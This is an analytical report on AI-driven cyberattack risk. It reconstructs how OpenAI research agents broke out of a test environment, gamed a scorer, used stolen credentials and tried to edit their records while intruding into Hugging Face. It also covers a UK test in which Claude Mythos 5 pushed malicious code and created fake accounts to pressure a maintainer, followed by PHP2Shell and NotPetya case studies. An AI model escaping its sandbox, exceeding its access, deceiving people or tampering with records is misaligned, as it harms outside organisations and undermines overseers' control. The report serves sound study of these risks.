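Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the company's side. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists how many actions investigators recovered for each day.

| Date in July 2026 | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up remote control |
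| 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 | 7,677 | Moving through Hugging Face's live systems |
| 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

The first recovered action came at 02:28 UTC on July 9, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents reached Hugging Face's live systems on July 11, and the company shut them out on July 13. Of the 17,613 actions, 44% took place on July 11.

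The damage was small. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. This was probably the most important limit on the harm, because developers all over the world download files from the site and run them on their own computers.

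Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate the intrusion. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company first tried commercial frontier models, but their safety rules blocked requests involving malware. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. The attackers, meanwhile, were running without some of their usual safeguards.

By the time Hugging Face shut the agents out, most of them had stopped because they had reached the files they were looking for. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible almost by accident. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the activity. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack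 was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

Outsiders' knowledge of the agents depends heavily on what OpenAI allowed METR to study. Almost all the data came from July 7 to 13, although the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that. METR's investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they relied on OpenAI's models to read many of the transcripts. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a small part in the attack. One AI summary played down an act that METR considered plainly deceptive. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about motives.

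### What the attack required and what it lacked

The agents were very good at attacking computers. Without a person directing them, they found previously unknown flaws, used credentials from several organisations and gained control of live systems at a large technology company. A year earlier, Dubber and Lazar had written that an AI agent that could choose its own route to a goal was possible but did not yet exist.

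In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), a security engineer, considers the break-in an operational failure by OpenAI more than a display of AI ability. Every agent could reach a shared component that had network access, which is a well-known design mistake. Makers of web browsers have long assumed that an attacker will eventually escape from an isolated environment, so they add further barriers and monitoring.

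Better engineering would very likely have contained these agents, but the skill premise is about attacks on networks as they are. Most organisations have fewer security specialists than OpenAI, so if OpenAI made a mistake this basic while testing a model's hacking ability, an attacker can expect to find similar mistakes elsewhere.

Nothing in the attack required the agents to improve themselves. They got better at their task as a group by sharing scripts, credentials and notes, so an agent that joined late could start from what the others had found. This resembles the growing toolkit described earlier as a borderline case of self-improvement. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on June 11, which could read messages left by earlier models. But OpenAI did the training, and the messages were about cheating and breaking into systems. They made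 the agents better at this particular job, and there is no sign that the agents were designing a more capable AI.

The agents also had no apparent wish to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the intrusion an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. An AI might therefore cause a cyber catastrophe while pursuing something trivial, even if it doesn't hate people and no malicious person is involved. The trivial goal also limited the damage, because an agent looking for information about a scorer has no reason to erase a company's servers. A criminal or an enemy government with the same access might have erased them on the first day.

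The evidence for the reach premise is weaker. Hundreds of agents worked on one target at once, which no ordinary team of hackers could match. But their models ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have ended the attack by stopping the test. The Toronto worm could move its model to captured machines, but the model was small. A swarm with the skill of OpenAI's agents and the worm's independence would be much harder to stop, but nobody has publicly demonstrated one.

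### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

An evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also went wrong in July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

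The testers had given Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so it did not have to escape from anything. But it did try to fool a human, which OpenAI's agents rarely did, since most of their tricks were meant for an automatic scorer. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

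The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. At the least, the incident shows that OpenAI's models are not the only ones that attack outsiders during a test.

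### Amodei's forecast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards.

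Amodei notes that OpenAI's agents attacked companies that had nothing to do with their task, and that some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a swarm with "greater *capabilities* but a similar level of *misalignment*" (goals its developers did not intend) could have caused a catastrophe. He adds that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, so a swarm with greater capabilities may not be far away. He also mentions less severe incidents at other companies, including his own, to argue that OpenAI's mistakes are not the whole problem.

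This reasoning assumes that the agents did little damage because they weren't capable enough. METR's findings suggest that their narrow goal also limited the damage. A more capable swarm with the same goal might copy the files sooner and stop. A swarm would build a persistent botnet only if it had a reason to keep control of other people's computers after finishing its immediate task.

There is some evidence of such a reason. Part of the group sought credentials and infrastructure that it could share, and Don't Worry About the Vase describes gaining general knowledge and capability as a clear secondary motive. More computers would help an agent with almost any task, including a harmless one, so a future swarm that worked for months instead of days might acquire them. A person could also give it the goal, in which case it would not need to be misaligned.

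Amodei's explanation for the speed of progress creates a problem for the order premise. He says progress is accelerating mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI, which he calls recursive self-improvement. The models in the botnet could stay as their developers left them, like the 200 IQ Stuxnet. But if developers can build a swarm that capable by September 2027 only because AI is speeding up their research, some form of self-improvement will already be under way. As with Dubber and Lazar's military agents, the catastrophe could then come after self-improvement has begun but before superintelligence.

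The essay uses the forecast to support a plan for slowing down AI development. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours that the industry should "pace the frontier". In the statement Franzen quotes, Altman endorses caution but does not mention a botnet, so the statement should not count as a second expert's support for the forecast.

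### What "take over the internet" would require

Botnets are already a familiar problem. In March 2026 the US Justice Department, working with Germany and Canada, acted against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices. Most were cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, according to DoNews' article on Amodei's warning, *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). The operators sold other criminals access to the devices, and the botnets carried out hundreds of thousands of attacks. An early version of Mirai, a 2016 botnet, took over many of its devices by trying just 64 common combinations of username and password.

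Three million devices are only about 0.015% of the roughly 20 billion connected to the internet. They were also among the easiest to capture, since people tend to install a camera or router and then forget about it. Phones, bank computers and cloud servers run different software, so a flaw in one company's routers is useless against another company's phones. Defences also differ between owners, and a hospital may have backups that a swarm cannot reach while a small business may have none.

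A swarm could not take over the internet by repeating the Hugging Face attack on one organisation after another. About 700 agents took part over four and a half days. If all of them had worked the whole time, the attack would have used 3,150 agent-days:

700 agents × 4.5 days = 3,150 agent-days

At that rate, attacking a million organisations would take about 3 billion agent-days. The real figure would be lower, because many agents joined late or tried the same thing as others, and a swarm could reuse its tools. But even if each attack took only a thousandth as many agent-days, 10,000 agents would need most of a year.

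A faster route would be to attack something that many organisations share, such as an operating system, a large cloud company or a service that distributes software updates. OpenAI's agents may already have tried a small version of this. Researchers linked them to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a site where programmers download software components. When DoNews reported this in September, RubyGems had not confirmed that the agents were responsible.

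A swarm's capabilities would depend on which computers it controlled. With a billion home devices, it could make almost any website unreachable by flooding it with traffic, but it could not change a bank's records. It might disrupt a large part of the economy if it controlled the main systems of a few cloud companies, even with hardly any home devices. People could describe either case as taking over the internet, but the two would require very different attacks.

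The botnet would also have to be persistent, which is harder than breaking in once. Owners discover infections, install updates and replace equipment. A botnet stops growing when it loses machines as quickly as it gains them, so its size settles at:

machines gained per day ÷ share of infected machines lost per day

Suppose a swarm captures 100,000 machines a day and owners clean 2% of the infected machines each day. These are invented numbers.

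100,000 ÷ 0.02 = 5 million machines

The swarm would have to capture 20 million new machines every day to hold a billion at the same cleaning rate. If an emergency response raised that rate from 2% to 20% a day, the original botnet would shrink from 5 million machines to 500,000.

AI could change both parts of this calculation. A swarm could search for a new flaw whenever owners fixed the last one, which would let it keep infecting machines. It could also study how defenders were finding its infections and hide the rest better. Mirai could do neither by itself. But defenders can use AI too, as Hugging Face did, and they can coordinate through internet providers and software companies that already have access to their customers' machines.

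### The dispute over feasibility

Security specialists interviewed by the news site Axios objected to the forecast. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who considers taking over the entire internet expensive and nearly impossible, even for AI agents. Dhamani thinks the better question is what "take over" means in practice. Amodei does not say in the essay which systems the swarm would control, how it would capture them or how long it would keep them. Greg Notch of the security company Expel calls the idea "far-fetched" and complains that anyone can invent such plots without showing how they would happen.

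Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, raises a more specific problem. An AI swarm needs models and computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs its operator very little once the devices are infected. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company providing it can notice the activity and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the computers. Lee calls this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

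The cost of computing power would limit a swarm that had to run an AI model to control each device. But the swarm could use AI to find a flaw and write the attack, then use an ordinary program to infect millions of devices and carry out orders. It could also run on stolen computing power, as the Toronto worm can. Lee's objection is strongest against a swarm that depends on the largest models, which are the hardest to run unnoticed on someone else's hardware.

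Sabin also points out that OpenAI had switched off the agents' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous activity. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack, which is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary customer could launch the same swarm today. It is less reassuring about AI companies' own tests, in which they turn safeguards off on purpose, or about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, described several cases of attackers switching to open-weight models after Claude's safeguards got in their way.

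Other specialists in the same article held views closer to Amodei's. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti argued that thousands of agents could cause serious disruption by making "good enough" decisions very quickly. Researchers at the company Calif had recently used AI to help build a worm for the messaging app WeChat. The worm could take over an account, read its private messages and spread to its contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

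Madduluri's claim is easier to believe than Amodei's, and it may be enough for the 200 IQ Stuxnet scenario. Most of Dhamani's objection would not apply to a swarm that broke into one major software provider, because the swarm would not have to defeat every kind of network separately. Whether the damage would amount to a global catastrophe is a question about the harm premise. The WeChat worm also had human researchers behind it, so it is evidence of what AI adds to a skilled team, and much weaker evidence of what a swarm could do alone.

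Almost three months after the essay, no one had publicly reported an AI-run botnet on anything like the scale Amodei described. That is only weak evidence against him, since the earlier of his two deadlines is March 2027. The argument over AI companies' control of their agents has continued. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony to the US Senate on September 30 about the Hugging Face attack and similar risks across the industry. A week later, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour and recommended protecting monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. OpenAI's agents had tried to edit their records in July, but the investigators saw no case in which they changed the original transcripts. A swarm that could change them would be much harder to remove.

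### Evidence to look for by September 2027

The 12 months in Amodei's forecast end on September 12, 2027. His forecast is about what a swarm could do, so a year without an internet takeover would not prove him wrong. A government or company might have a swarm that capable and never release it.

The clearest evidence for the forecast would be a botnet that AI agents ran without human help and that defenders could not remove. It would have to include very different systems, such as phones, home routers and servers at several cloud companies, and have its own supply of computing power so that one company could not switch it off. A reasonable minimum would be 30 million machines still working a month after a coordinated attempt to shut the botnet down. That is ten times as many machines as the four botnets from March 2026 combined, but only 0.15% of 20 billion devices, so it would support a modest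 reading of "take over" and fall far short of the entire internet.

A controlled test could provide evidence without the damage. Researchers could build a large closed network with many kinds of equipment, give the defenders their own AI, and release a swarm of the strongest available models with the safeguards off. If the swarm captured most of the network and held it for weeks while the defenders repaired and replaced machines, Amodei's worry would look justified. The Toronto experiment was a small step in this direction, but it had no defenders.

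His forecast would look too pessimistic if, in the same test, a swarm captured the neglected machines in the first few days and then lost machines faster than it found new ones. It would also look too pessimistic if AI-run botnets appeared in the real world by September 2027 but stayed as small as ordinary ones, or collapsed when a company closed an account or a data centre shut down a few servers.

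Another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would only confirm that agents can attack a company while running on their developer's computers. An attack on one software provider that cost tens of billions of dollars would support Madduluri, but it would not show that a swarm could persist across the internet. If AI companies slow down as Amodei proposes, a weak swarm in September 2027 would be poor evidence against his forecast, which he based on the pace of progress in 2026.

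## The PHP flaws of October 2026: attackers and defenders with the same AI

On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server without a password. PHP is a programming language that assembles web pages on the server. An estimated 70% of websites use it, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). AI-assisted audits had shown how dangerous the flaws were.

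This kind of flaw would be useful to a swarm of AI agents trying to take over much of the internet, because so many organisations use the same software. Attackers began trying to exploit it within hours of a leak, and at least one group had the same AI tools as the defenders. But only dozens of break-ins had been reported by the end of October. This makes the episode a useful test of the reach premise.

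### Two years from the first sign to a fix

PHP limits how much memory each request may use. If a request reaches the limit at the wrong moment, PHP can leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker who controls that data may be able to make the server run commands. In the second, similar flaw, PHP can keep using an earlier request's memory after a fatal error. Both flaws are in parts of PHP that almost every request uses, as The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains. The foundation pays some of the language's core developers.

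One of those developers noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, while fixing something else that an outside audit had found. Nobody could show at the time that it would let an attacker run code. The security team proposed several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking add-ons that many websites depend on. The team worked by consensus and had few people who understood this part of PHP, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

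AI-assisted audits made the problem urgent. In 2026 the foundation had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. As part of that programme, the security company Calif began an audit on July 30. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported a way to run code on a server. It had the same cause as the problem from 2024, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day.

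It is worrying that two teams found the same flaw on the same day, because a third team with similar tools might have found it that month and kept quiet. Calif and OpenAI may have been using closely related tools, which would make the coincidence less surprising, but criminals and spies can buy access to many of the same models. If one of them had also found the flaw on August 11, they would have had 71 days to use it before a fix came out.

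The PHP team needed those 71 days because fixing the flaw took longer than finding it. Developers had to choose a repair, write it for several versions of PHP and make sure it didn't break millions of websites. They also had to deal with everything else AI was finding. Between July 1 and mid-October, the team published 15 security flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but the foundation says a person makes every decision and works on every fix.

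### The leak and the first week

The team planned to release the fixes on October 22, but the official identifiers of the two flaws began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on October 20. The flaws soon became known as PHP2Shell. Deniz (2026), in *php2shell*, recalls that the official advice was to take websites offline until the fix arrived. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

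Both attackers and defenders acted before PHP released a fix. The security company OffSeq runs honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers send them. Its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first request that looked like an attack to 21:57 UTC on October 20, about seven hours after the leak. At 10:37 the next morning, a filter from the company CrowdSec blocked an attempt on a customer's server, 24 minutes after CrowdSec had switched the filter on. Going by the times in CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), PHP's fix came out at about 14:00, 23 hours after the leak.

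InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that Amazon had recorded an even earlier attempt, four days before the fix and so three days before the leak. Somebody outside the small group preparing the release may already have known about the flaw, although a single attempt could also have come from a researcher who knew about it.

Attempts increased over the following days. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on October 23 that operators of a Mirai-based botnet had joined the attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that a research group in Delft had counted more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries by the morning of October 26.

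Successful attacks were much rarer. The first detailed public evidence of them came from Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity, whose decoy servers recorded attackers running 35 commands on October 24. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, notes that Karimi had set up the decoys to favour the attack, so the result proved that the attack could work but not that it would work on an ordinary server. Two days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and gave federal agencies until October 29 to fix them.

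On October 23 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked a break-in at a European government agency to the PHP flaws. It withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. On October 29 Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that another company, GreyNoise, had seen at least six successful attacks.

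### The attack on the firewalls

The most serious known attack was on firewalls, not websites. A firewall controls which traffic may enter a network, and many have a management page that runs on PHP. The Israeli security company Dream found the records of an attacker, probably Chinese, who had broken into about two dozen of them. Greig's account shows how the attacker narrowed down the targets:

| Stage | Number of firewalls |
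|---|---|
| Visible on the internet | about 19,000 |
| Answered a request for their software version | about 5,000 |
| In the four chosen countries, with a suitable version | 240 |
| Broken into | 24 |
| Attacked further, in a network affiliated with the US government | 2 |

The attack therefore worked on 10% of the final list. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports 25 compromised servers, three of them in the government-affiliated network. The PHP flaw alone did not give the attacker full control, so the attacker combined it with a Linux flaw that had been public since May. On most of the firewalls, the attacker left only a small program for getting back in later. In the government-affiliated network, the attacker stole passwords and a list of users, and Dream thinks the attacker probably still had access when its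 report was published.

AI probably helped with the attack. Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code installed on the attacker's computers, along with a hacking tool set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The company also thinks AI helped write the attacker's nearly 40 scripts, because their structure and comments were consistent. The installed tools are better evidence than the writing style, but they show only that the attacker had AI, not which parts of the attack it carried out. Someone also had to choose to target firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

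Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks on its firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026). But Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that, as of October 30, attackers had not broken into any site running WordPress, the most popular program for building websites.

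The difference probably comes from how uniform the targets are. Every firewall with the same software release has the same version of PHP and similar memory settings, so an attacker can buy or copy one, perfect the attack in private and then use it on the rest. Dream's evidence suggests that this attacker began in a laboratory. Two websites may have almost nothing in common except PHP, so PHP's 70% share of websites greatly overstates how far one attack could reach. Langner's worry about standardised industrial controllers applies better to the firewalls than to the web.

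### Why most websites escaped

Fast patching, the most comforting explanation, can't explain why attackers mostly failed in the first week, because they also mostly failed against honeypots, which don't get patched. As of October 23, one honeypot operator, HoneyLabs, had not seen a single attempt that could have succeeded. Many real servers also remained vulnerable. Arghire reported on October 30 that more than 22.6 million systems on the internet were still potentially affected. That figure may be too high, because Linux suppliers often fix a program without changing its version number, but even a tenth of it would be more than two million systems.

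The attack was also hard to carry out. Luitjes (2026), in *I want my Wednesday back*, examined the best public version of it. A busy website handles visitors with many copies of PHP at once, called workers. The attacker has to get several requests in a row to the same worker and also needs to know exactly which build of PHP the server runs. Luitjes, a freelance developer who stresses that he is not a specialist in such attacks, estimated what it would take to guess. With 50 common builds, 1,000 possible numbers of workers and 10 seconds for each attempt, trying everything once would take almost six days:

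50 × 1,000 × 10 seconds = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

Other visitors' requests would spoil many of the attempts, so the attacker would have to try each combination repeatedly. So many connections might slow the site or take it offline, and the owner would probably notice. A small site with few visitors and standard settings would be easier to attack, which fits Karimi's results.

CrowdSec's data also suggest the attack wasn't spreading by itself. The company saw 1,187 addresses send attack requests in the first five days, but the number of new addresses levelled off at about 130 a day from Friday to Sunday. If captured servers had been attacking others in large numbers, that figure should have kept rising.

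Because early warning had let the developers work on the fix since August, the leak shortened their schedule by only about a day. Without the reports from Calif and OpenAI, a leak or an attack might have come while the problem was still unsolved, as it had been since 2024. Filters like CrowdSec's could also block many attacks on websites whose owners had not yet installed a fix. But somebody used the PHP flaws to get past Cloudflare's filters, which protect a large share of the web, after the company invited the public to try.

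Adrian Sanabria, who writes about security on Substack, attributed the result partly to luck, because the flaws were "*really* tricky to exploit". He added that Calif and another security company, Trail of Bits, apparently had working attacks that they had not released. According to the SC Media UK article, the head of Trail of Bits said its attack worked on standard, busy servers with many workers, got past the usual protections and gained full control of the machine.

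That is the most important fact about the episode for the 200 IQ Stuxnet scenario. If the Trail of Bits attack works as described, a skilled enough attacker could overcome the obstacles that Luitjes calculated. The web was safe partly because the people who knew how to attack it chose not to. A 200 IQ Stuxnet would presumably have found a reliable method too, and somebody could have used it against millions of unpatched servers in the first days.

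Ordinary attackers with ordinary access to AI did not get that far. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said the entire industry had spent nearly a week "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", meaning it had paid for AI models to work on the problem. His answer to whether anyone was carrying out reliable, indiscriminate attacks was still "a firm 'No.'" So in October 2026, AI was better at finding this flaw than at turning it into an attack that worked everywhere. This evidence covers only one pair of flaws and one week, though, and companies such as Trail of Bits had strong reasons to keep their best results private.

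Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted to what people were calling "Black October". Luitjes thinks the companies selling AI security products did, because some of them had told people to patch within 15 minutes. He was right that this advice was an overreaction. But on October 21, nobody outside Calif, Trail of Bits and perhaps a few others could have known how long a reliable attack would take to appear. Everyone else could find out only by waiting, which meant leaving their servers unpatched.

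### The race between a fix and an attack

Defenders with AI have a clear advantage because they can search their own code before they release it, and no attacker can use the flaws they remove. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed, but the number of flaws is finite, so enough searching might eventually leave few to find. When a company keeps its source code secret, its defenders also have the advantage of reading the original, although AI is making it easier for outsiders to reconstruct it. PHP's source code is public, so attackers and defenders could read the same code.

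The defender loses much of this advantage after finding a flaw. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, since they can compare the old code with the new, and an AI that is good at reading code can do this quickly. The attacker then has to build one working attack, while millions of owners each have to install the fix.

The PHP flaws give a rough idea of how fast attackers and defenders can move. The firewall attacker was breaking into machines by October 23 or 24, two or three days after the fix. According to Deniz, a researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server where $2,000 in Bitcoin had been left as a challenge. WannaCry, by comparison, appeared about two months after Microsoft's fix.

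Installation varied much more. Deniz describes a client with more than 300 websites, some of which nobody had touched for years. About 100 could already run the new PHP, another 100 or so needed a newer operating system or a different server, and the rest had old code that the new version would have broken. Five people, each with a Claude subscription, got them all ready in 24 hours. Claude Code, which the firewall attacker also had installed, did much of the work of repairing the old code, and the people tested each site before switching it over.

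Many organisations couldn't start that quickly. InfoQ describes operators who spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) found that many servers were running outdated versions. PHP no longer supports version 8.1 or anything older, so the owners of those servers had to move to a newer version or apply a limited correction to the source code themselves. Federal agencies had a legal deadline, but it was eight days after the release.

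A simple calculation shows why the difference between these speeds matters. Suppose that owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines in each fixed period. The share still open when a working attack appears is then:

share still open = 0.5^(days until the attack ÷ days to fix half)

The table uses two attack delays, 60 days as with WannaCry and 2 days as with the firewalls. The patching speeds are invented.

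| Time to fix half of the machines | Still open after 60 days | Still open after 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | almost none | 25% |
| 1 week | 0.3% | 82% |
| 6 months | 79% | 99% |

Faster attacks do the most harm in the middle row, to organisations that patch within a few weeks. These organisations used to be fairly safe from attacks built on known flaws, and AI may take that safety away. Faster attacks make little difference in the bottom row, because the slowest owners were already exposed. The calculation leaves out failed attacks, which are the reason the 82% did not turn into a disaster in October. It also leaves out flaws that attackers find first, when every machine is vulnerable on the first day.

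Fixing a flaw once may not be enough either. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that on November 19 PHP released fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the repair for PHP2Shell was incomplete. Another flaw, reported four days later, reopened the same route by letting an attacker run code by interrupting PHP while it was saving a visitor's session (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). Owners had to update again after each release. The new flaws could mean that defenders are clearing out old mistakes faster than ever, or that far more remain than anyone thought, and both are probably true of a program this old.

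### Why industrial control systems stay unpatched

A water company can't restart the controllers that run its pumps at short notice, as a web host can with a server. Operators usually install updates to industrial control systems during a planned shutdown, which may come only once a year. Before that, the manufacturer has to check that the update works with its equipment, and the operator often wants to test it too. A faulty update could stop a pump or disable a safety system, so leaving a known flaw unfixed for a while can be the more careful choice. The equipment may also stay in use for decades, long after the maker of its software has stopped issuing fixes.

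The firewalls had a milder form of the same problem. They used PHP 8.0.30, which PHP's developers no longer supported, and their owners had to wait for the manufacturer to add the fix to its own software. Sanabria listed old home routers, storage devices and business appliances that also contain PHP, often without their owners knowing. He considered them low risk as long as they were not exposed to untrusted networks, and thought people should patch their public websites first.

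Operators of control systems also try to keep attackers from reaching their equipment at all, because they can't patch it quickly. This works only where the equipment is actually isolated. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo warned that attackers could use the firewall attacker's method, searching the internet for a particular product and then filtering by version, to find industrial equipment that someone had connected by mistake. A firewall is often what separates a plant's controllers from the internet, and an intruder who controls it may be able to reach machines that haven't been updated for years.

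The firewalls were where the PHP episode came closest to the kind of harm that the 200 IQ Stuxnet scenario requires, though very few machines were involved. Breaking into a million small websites would cause more disruption on the first day, but access to a few hundred well-chosen firewalls might do more lasting damage if the attacker also knew how to operate the systems behind them. Operators can make such an attack much harder by taking the firewalls' management pages off the public internet, which doesn't require changing any controllers.

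## How much damage a cyberattack can do: NotPetya, power cuts and modelled blackouts

An attacker who breaks into a power company's firewall still has to turn that access into harm. The harm premise requires mass death or a lasting breakdown of essential services, and no cyberattack so far has come close to either. The worst may be NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in June 2017. In 2018, the White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history".

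NotPetya disabled Windows computers by encrypting them. It displayed a ransom note as a disguise, but victims could not get their data back by paying.

### How NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine

The hackers broke into the company that makes M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for paying taxes, and hid a backdoor in the program's updates. About a million businesses used M.E.Doc, or 80% of those in Ukraine, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). Customers began installing the altered update on June 22, and five days later the hackers used the backdoor to release NotPetya.

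NotPetya had two main ways to spread inside a network. EternalBlue, an attack stolen from the US National Security Agency, worked on computers whose owners had not installed Microsoft's fix. Mimikatz, a tool that reads passwords from a computer's memory, let the malware log in even to computers that had the fix. One infected machine that an administrator had recently used could therefore bring down a whole network.

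NotPetya disrupted Maersk, a Danish company with nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), an administrator logged in to an infected server at Maersk's Ukrainian office on June 26. The next day, NotPetya spread through the company's worldwide network in seven minutes and disabled it within about an hour. Cranes and gates stopped working properly at 17 of Maersk's 76 ports. Truckers queued outside, refrigerated containers needed emergency power, and employees took orders through WhatsApp and Gmail.

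Three-quarters of the reported NotPetya infections were in Ukraine, but the malware reached at least 65 countries. In Russia, it hit the state-owned energy companies Rosneft and Gazprom.

Maersk recovered partly by luck. Its network depended on about 150 servers called domain controllers, which control who can use which system. Each could restore the others, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected its office. The internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain. Maersk restored its main applications in 13 days and replaced 49,000 computers and 3,500 servers. Steinberg and colleagues write that full recovery took nearly two months.

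### What the $10 billion includes

The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. Steinberg and colleagues attribute it to a White House assessment, although the White House publicly said only "billions of dollars". The drug company Merck lost $870 million, the delivery company FedEx $400 million, Maersk up to $350 million and the snack maker Mondelez nearly $190 million. These losses total about $1.8 billion, so more than 80% of the estimate must come from victims that are less well known or never published a figure.

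NotPetya's estimated $10 billion in damage equalled a little more than an hour of the world's economic output in 2017. The attack was a disaster for some companies, but most people outside Ukraine would have known about it only from the news.

Some of the harm was more serious than lost sales. Merck had to interrupt production of medical products, including vaccines. Heritage Valley Health System, which runs two hospitals in Pennsylvania, lost access to its surgery, radiology and cardiology computers for about a week. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, a 2020 announcement of criminal charges, describes this outage as a threat to public health. Prosecutors have not proved the allegations in court. Most other U.S. hospitals were working normally at the time, which would not be true in an attack that disabled hospitals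 everywhere.

### Two power cuts in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies, striking each company within 30 minutes of the others. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) explains that several people opened the circuit breakers remotely, using ordinary remote-access tools and, probably, stolen passwords. The attackers also wiped computers and ruined devices that connect substations to the control room. They made thousands of calls to one company's call centre so that customers could not report outages.

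The companies restored power within about six hours by switching to manual operation. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rated the effect on Ukraine's electricity system as low, because the outage was short and affected few of the country's customers. But Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, write in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* that the companies then had to do without automation for almost a year. They warn against treating the six-hour recovery as a success for cybersecurity. Power came back quickly because the operators still knew how to run the grid by hand.

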